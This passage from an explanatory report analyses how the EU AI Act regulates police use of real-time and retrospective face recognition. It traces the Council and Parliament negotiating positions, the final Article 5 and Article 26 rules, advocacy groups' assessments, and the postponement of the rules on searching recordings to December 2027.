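| Threats | Imminent threats to life or physical safety, and terrorist attacks | Adds threats to critical infrastructure and to health | Police could scan crowds in a much broader range of situations |
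| Suspects | Crimes that allow a European Arrest Warrant and carry a maximum of at least three years | Adds other crimes that carry at least five years | Protection would vary with each country's criminal law, and use would spread |
| Borders | No explicit exclusion of border control areas | Border control areas do not count as publicly accessible | Authorities could use remote surveillance on people who are already at high risk |
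| Public register | No general exemption for police or migration authorities | Exempts their high-risk systems | The most vulnerable groups would lose a protection the Act should give them |

The objection about criminal law is strong. If one country punishes an offence with up to five years in prison and its neighbour with up to four, police could scan crowds for suspects on one side of the border but not the other. A government could also widen its own powers by raising a sentence. The Council might have answered that national parliaments set sentences to reflect how serious they consider a crime, but the ban would still apply differently in each country.

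AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the Council also wanted to exclude national security from the whole Act. This would matter more than another exception, because police who rely on an exception must still follow the Act's conditions, such as prior authorisation, whereas a government that can invoke national security would not have to follow any of them.

### France's role

France prepared many of these changes while it chaired the Council in the first half of 2022. Statewatch's *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence* published a French draft that dropped the word "imminent", added the safety of physical infrastructure and introduced the five-year threshold. The draft also removed the specific mention of missing children, even though searching for them was among the most persuasive reasons for having exceptions.

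*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, by the journalists Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence had to stay "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

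France had a legal argument, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that the EU's highest court interprets this exception very narrowly and expects governments to justify it. In Vogiatzoglou's view, private companies that help with national security remain subject to EU law.

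Governments kept pressing for exceptions into the final weeks of negotiation. In November 2023 France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes for which police could use real-time RBI, and Greece demanded that the ban exclude prisons and border zones. The French delegation also warned that if the law did not permit wider use of AI, companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role".

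Germany and Austria openly disagreed with the Council's broad exceptions, according to EDRi. Germany's coalition parties had promised in November 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public. Italy supported France, although its own data protection authority had rejected a live face recognition system for the police earlier that year.

### The Parliament's vote of June 2023

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That vote was on the whole text, and support for the ban on face recognition was narrower. MEPs voted separately on several of the biometric provisions, and EDRi reported majorities of 38 to 94 votes. The centre-right European People's Party tried to add exceptions for terrorist attacks and missing people, although its own negotiators had accepted the deal in committee. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* confirms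 that the party's amendments failed.

The Parliament wanted a complete ban on real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces. Its rule on using RBI on recordings, known as post RBI, was less strict, and summaries of it differ. Ceraulo and Reis wrote that police could use post RBI either with a judge's approval or in an investigation of a serious crime. If that were right, police could have searched footage for a murder suspect without asking a judge.

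In fact the Parliament required both judicial authorisation and a link to a serious offence. Chambers, a legal publisher, paraphrased the provision as a ban on using post RBI to analyse recorded footage of publicly accessible spaces unless a judge has authorised the use in advance and it is strictly necessary in connection with a specific serious offence. The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also limits the exception to law enforcement, for prosecuting serious crimes and only after judicial authorisation.

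The Parliament therefore gave the coalition most of what it wanted on live scanning, and its rule on recordings came close to CDT Europe's conditions for targeted scanning. EDRi called the vote the campaign's biggest achievement so far but was disappointed that police could still use post RBI. MEPs also rejected, by 27 votes, a proposal to ban automated analysis of people's behaviour in public, which France was planning for the 2024 Olympics. The trilogues began that evening.

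### Where the three sides disagreed

Nobody seriously disputed that a live search for one person scans everyone who passes the camera. The governments' case depends on treating a check that finds no match as a minor intrusion, because it has no consequences for the person scanned. EDRi and CDT Europe argue that the check itself interferes with that person's rights. CDT Europe's alternative, targeted scanning, works with a photograph or a recording, but not with a live camera when the person sought has yet to be found.

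The sides also disagreed about how far to rely on judges to authorise scans. CDT Europe trusted them with targeted scans only, and the coalition did not want them to authorise any RBI in public. When police want to identify one suspect, a judge can ask what evidence links that person to a crime. A request to scan a station is harder to assess, because it affects thousands of people who have no chance to object, and almost any request will look reasonable if the threat is serious enough. The governments could reply that courts already approve phone taps, which also record innocent callers, although a tap is tied to a suspect's line rather than to a place.

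The Council's own text weakened its case on this point because it gave judges the least control in the cases where governments most want to use the technology. Police could start scanning without approval in urgent cases. According to Ceraulo and Reis, the Council would also have let them use high-risk systems that had not passed the required assessment, without a judge's permission, in exceptional circumstances such as a threat to life.

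The Commission and the Council treated delay as a reason for lighter rules on identifying people in recordings, while EDRi thought it could make the harm worse. An archive can show police where someone went and whom they met over months or years, while a live system shows where that person is now. Extra time to check a match can prevent a mistaken arrest, but it does not help a journalist's source whom the software identifies correctly.

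## How the final AI Act compares with the demands

The trilogues ended in December 2023 with a compromise on police use of face recognition. MEPs gave up the full ban on real-time RBI they had voted for in June. Biometric Update called this a departure from the Parliament's position in *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The governments kept exceptions for the police, but for fewer crimes than they had wanted. Negotiators also added a rule on when police need authorisation for post RBI.

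### Live scanning under Article 5

Article 5(1)(h), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces from the official version of the Act, bans police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

1. to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
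3. to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The first exception now covers any missing person, whether or not there has been a crime. The third exception is narrower than in the Commission's draft, which relied on the 32 offences of the European Arrest Warrant and a three-year sentence threshold. In the text that the Council of the EU (2024) adopted, Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and sabotage. Fraud and corruption are on the warrant list but not in the annex. The annex does include environmental crime, so the exception may still cover smugglers of exotic plants, an example EDRi gave, in countries where they face four years in prison.

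The final Act also omits the Council's separate exceptions for threats to health and to critical infrastructure. Part of the infrastructure exception remains in a recital, which states that serious disruption of infrastructure can itself create an imminent threat to life, for example by cutting off basic supplies.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. That law must name the objectives and offences for which police may request authorisation, and a government can choose fewer than the Act permits, or none. The police force must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise each use. They may do so only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and they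 must limit its duration, area and the people it concerns to what is strictly necessary. Police must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, each time they use the system.

These rules address much of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's criticism of the draft. A judge who has to limit the time and place of a scan cannot easily approve an open-ended search through a city's cameras. The Commission must also publish annual reports on real-time use, based on national figures that include the number of authorisation decisions and their outcomes.

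In an emergency, police can start scanning without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision. If the judge refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the data and results, but by then a scan of an afternoon's demonstration would already be over. A recital limits urgency to situations where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation beforehand. This answers CDT Europe's complaint that the draft left urgent cases undefined. Police can also register the system late in an emergency, but Article 5 does not let them postpone the impact assessment.

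### Recordings under Article 26

The ban does not cover post RBI, which is classed as a high-risk use. Under Article 26(10), police searching for a person already suspected or convicted of a crime must request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority in advance or within 48 hours. A court must be able to review an administrative authority's decision. Unlike the rule on live scanning, this one has no list of crimes or minimum sentence, so police could in principle search recordings for a shoplifter.

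Under the Act, police need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect, as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This is the typical case of targeted scanning, such as the search for a robber filmed by a street camera, and CDT Europe wanted a court to approve such searches beforehand. The authorisation rule applies mainly later, when police know whom they want and search recordings to find out where that person has been.

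Article 26(10) also forbids police to use post RBI "in an untargeted way, without any link" to a crime, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or the search for a specific missing person. This wording could forbid all untargeted searches or only those without such a link. A recital supports the stricter reading, since it calls for post RBI to be limited to particular people, places and periods, and rules out indiscriminate surveillance. But only the article binds the police, and a government that prefers the looser reading can argue that a single offence in a crowd provides the link.

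According to another recital, the Act does not require police to get prior authorisation before using an information system to identify someone who is present and refuses to give a name or cannot prove their identity. This covers the unconscious accident victim whom CDT Europe's conditions would have excluded. It probably also covers much of what the office called near real-time use, such as an officer photographing someone in the street.

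### Borders, national security and two opt-outs

The governments largely got their way on borders. The recital on publicly accessible spaces excludes prisons and border control, so the ban does not protect people at a crossing point. An airport may contain both publicly accessible and excluded spaces, and the Act leaves them to case-by-case assessment. The boundary was unclear enough that 17 MEPs asked the Commission to explain how publicly accessible spaces differ from others, for instance around schools (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024).

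The Act also excludes AI systems used for national security, whether a public body or a private company runs them. In *Privacy and Surveillance*, the second part of CDT Europe's series on the Act, Lazaro Cabrera (2024) gave the example of police looking for a terrorism suspect at a large gathering. The police could call the operation law enforcement and follow Article 5, or call it national security and try to avoid the Act. The EU's highest court reads such exceptions narrowly, and a recital brings a system back under the Act if anyone uses it for law enforcement or public security. But somebody would first have to find out about the operation and challenge how the government had classified it.

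Denmark and Ireland are partly exempt from the Act's rules on police RBI. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that most of the Act's other prohibitions rest on the internal market, while the rules on police RBI rest on the EU treaties' data protection article. The two countries' opt-outs from EU policing rules extend to laws based on that article. As a result, neither Article 5(1)(h) nor Article 26(10) binds the Danish police when they process personal data, and the Irish police are exempt wherever Ireland has stayed out of the related EU rules on police cooperation.

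### Seven demands and the final text

The table judges the wording of the Act against what CDT Europe asked for in 2023. It does not judge how police behave.

| CDT Europe's demand | Result | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Ban untargeted scanning by police | Partly met | Article 5(1)(h) bans live scanning in public, with exceptions. Article 26(10) restricts untargeted searches of recordings |
| Remove the police exceptions | Not met | Article 5(1)(h)(i) to (iii) keeps three |
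| Cover post RBI | Partly met | Article 5 leaves it out, but Article 26(10) limits it |
| Require a court's authorisation before targeted use | Partly met | Article 26(10) accepts an administrative authority and a late request, and exempts the first identification of a suspect |
| No arrest on a match alone | Met | Articles 5(3) and 26(10) forbid decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output |
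| Disclosure to the defence | Not met | Article 26(10) requires a record in the police file, which regulators can request. Article 26(11) leaves notice to suspects to an existing directive |
| Cover borders | Not met | Recital 19 excludes border control from the spaces in Article 5 |

The Act meets only one of the demands, and even that protection could prove weak. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, reports in its series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the Commission expects two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This should catch many mistakes, but two officers who agree that the same two photographs match may still have no other evidence against the person.

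A defence lawyer may see the police file under national law, but the Act itself gives no right to the search details that CDT Europe had listed.

### One protest, three searches

Suppose police film a demonstration of 5,000 people. Most march peacefully, and one person throws a stone through a shop window.

Article 5 forbids the police in most cases from comparing every face with a watchlist while the march is going on. Neither taking part in a protest nor breaking a window is an Annex II offence. But if officers have good evidence that a person wanted for armed robbery will be there, a judge in a country with the necessary law could approve a live search for that person along the route for the afternoon, with the software checking all 5,000 faces.

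If the police wait until the next day and run the whole recording through a database, Article 5 no longer applies. They cannot do this simply to learn who attended, since that purpose has no link to a crime. The broken window provides a link. Under the stricter reading of Article 26(10), they may look only for the stone-thrower. Under the looser one, they could try to identify everybody near the shop as a possible witness or accomplice, but they would still have to show that each use was strictly necessary to investigate the offence.

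Under the Act, police can crop a stone-thrower's face from footage and search for that person alone without authorisation, because this is an initial identification based on what the camera recorded. They must document the search and cannot arrest the person solely because the software produced a name. If the name is right and they want to trace the suspect through a week of street recordings, they must request authorisation within 48 hours.

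CDT Europe had warned in 2023 that police could evade a ban on live scanning by waiting a day. Two of the Act's recitals partly address this. One rules out using minor delays to get around the real-time rules, and the other says post RBI should not be used to circumvent them. Neither specifies how long a "significant delay" must be, and a police force that waits overnight for ordinary reasons would not clearly be circumventing the rules.

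### Verdicts on the text

Laura Lazaro Cabrera, CDT Europe's counsel and director of its equity and data programme, wrote the office's fullest assessment, in May 2024, rather than McGowan. She wrote that the exceptions to the real-time ban "threaten to swallow the rule", slightly softer wording than the office had used for the draft. She also pointed out that limiting live RBI to one specifically targeted person does not spare everyone else from being scanned.

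The paper is less convincing when it warns that the exception for serious crime needs no objective and verifiable link to an ongoing investigation. Article 5(3) allows authorisation only on objective evidence or clear indications, and the purpose has to be an investigation, a prosecution or the execution of a sentence. A judge who applies these rules properly should refuse a speculative request.

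The paper also contradicts itself on post RBI. Its text concludes that police must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, while its comparison table marks the assessment as "Not required". The text is right, because Article 27 requires public bodies to assess nearly all the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including RBI, before deploying them. The duty applies to the first use of a system, and police can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, so they do not need a new one for every search. The table also appears to be wrong about registration, since Article 26(8) requires public authorities to register the high-risk systems they use. However, police entries go into a closed section of the database, so they would not appear in the public register that CDT Europe wanted.

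EDRi was harsher. In December 2023 its policy adviser Ella Jakubowska objected that the EU had taken its first steps towards legalising live face recognition in public across the bloc. Strictly speaking, the Act does not do this. A recital states that the Act is not meant to provide the legal basis for processing personal data under the EU's police data protection directive, and police still need a national law. But EDRi had a point politically, because a government that wants live scanning can now copy the Act's three permitted purposes and present them as the European standard, which was harder before this list existed.

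The Future of Privacy Forum concluded that the same provisions leave very little room for lawful use because their conditions overlap, and it called the limits "a feature, not a bug". A police force has to assess the effect on rights in general, then convince an outside authority that the particular scan is necessary. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, since Lazaro Cabrera was mainly criticising the permitted purposes and the Future of Privacy Forum was praising the procedure. Broad purposes do less damage when judges examine each request closely, but if they approve requests routinely, the procedure only adds paperwork. The Future of Privacy Forum expected practice to differ between countries, because each one chooses its exceptions, its offences and the authority that decides.

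Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, also found gaps in the procedure. He pointed out that remote biometric identification systems need neither an impact assessment nor registration when they are tested in real-world conditions in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for trying out new technology. According to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, Korff thought this might allow their use in an emergency.

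### The ban in practice

Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices, which help authorities interpret the Act but do not bind the courts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the ban does not cover a shop that scans customers on its own behalf to detect theft, though high-risk rules apply. It also does not cover searches for missing people in countries where these are an administrative rather than a criminal task, and the GDPR applies instead. If there is a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, the guidelines also relax the rule that police may look for only one targeted person.

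A Hungarian law passed in March 2025 shows how much depends on the definition of real-time. It allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and the police to use face recognition to identify participants, who risked a fine. Attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence, so scanning the crowd live to find participants would breach Article 5. EDRi and other groups argued that the law was incompatible with the Act. The government's best defence would be that police who take still images from the footage and send them off for comparison are doing post RBI. That defence is less convincing if officers at the march can get a name within minutes, because the system then works much like a live one.

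National authorities gained the power to enforce the ban in August 2025, but about a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced any action over a prohibited practice. It also described responsibility as scattered, with different authorities in the same country sometimes enforcing different prohibitions. Earlier data protection cases on live or scraped face recognition offer little guidance on police use, because regulators brought them mainly against private companies such as Clearview AI.

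### The delay to December 2027

The rules on post RBI do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and amended the Act. It postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The third section includes Articles 26 and 27, so the Act will start requiring police to seek authorisation for a search of recordings and to assess its effect on rights 16 months later than planned. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities responsible.

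Until then, police who use post RBI have to follow the 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement. It lets them process biometric data to identify someone only when this is strictly necessary, with appropriate safeguards and under a national or EU law. However, the directive has no equivalent of the 48-hour rule or the explicit restriction on untargeted searches.

The ban on real-time biometric identification remains in force, and so does its requirement for an impact assessment, because Article 5 makes the assessment a condition of authorisation. Article 27, which sets out the details of the assessment, has been delayed, and the Commission had still not published the template in early 2026. A police force seeking authorisation would therefore have to write the assessment without one.

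A police force that already uses a post RBI system before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly.
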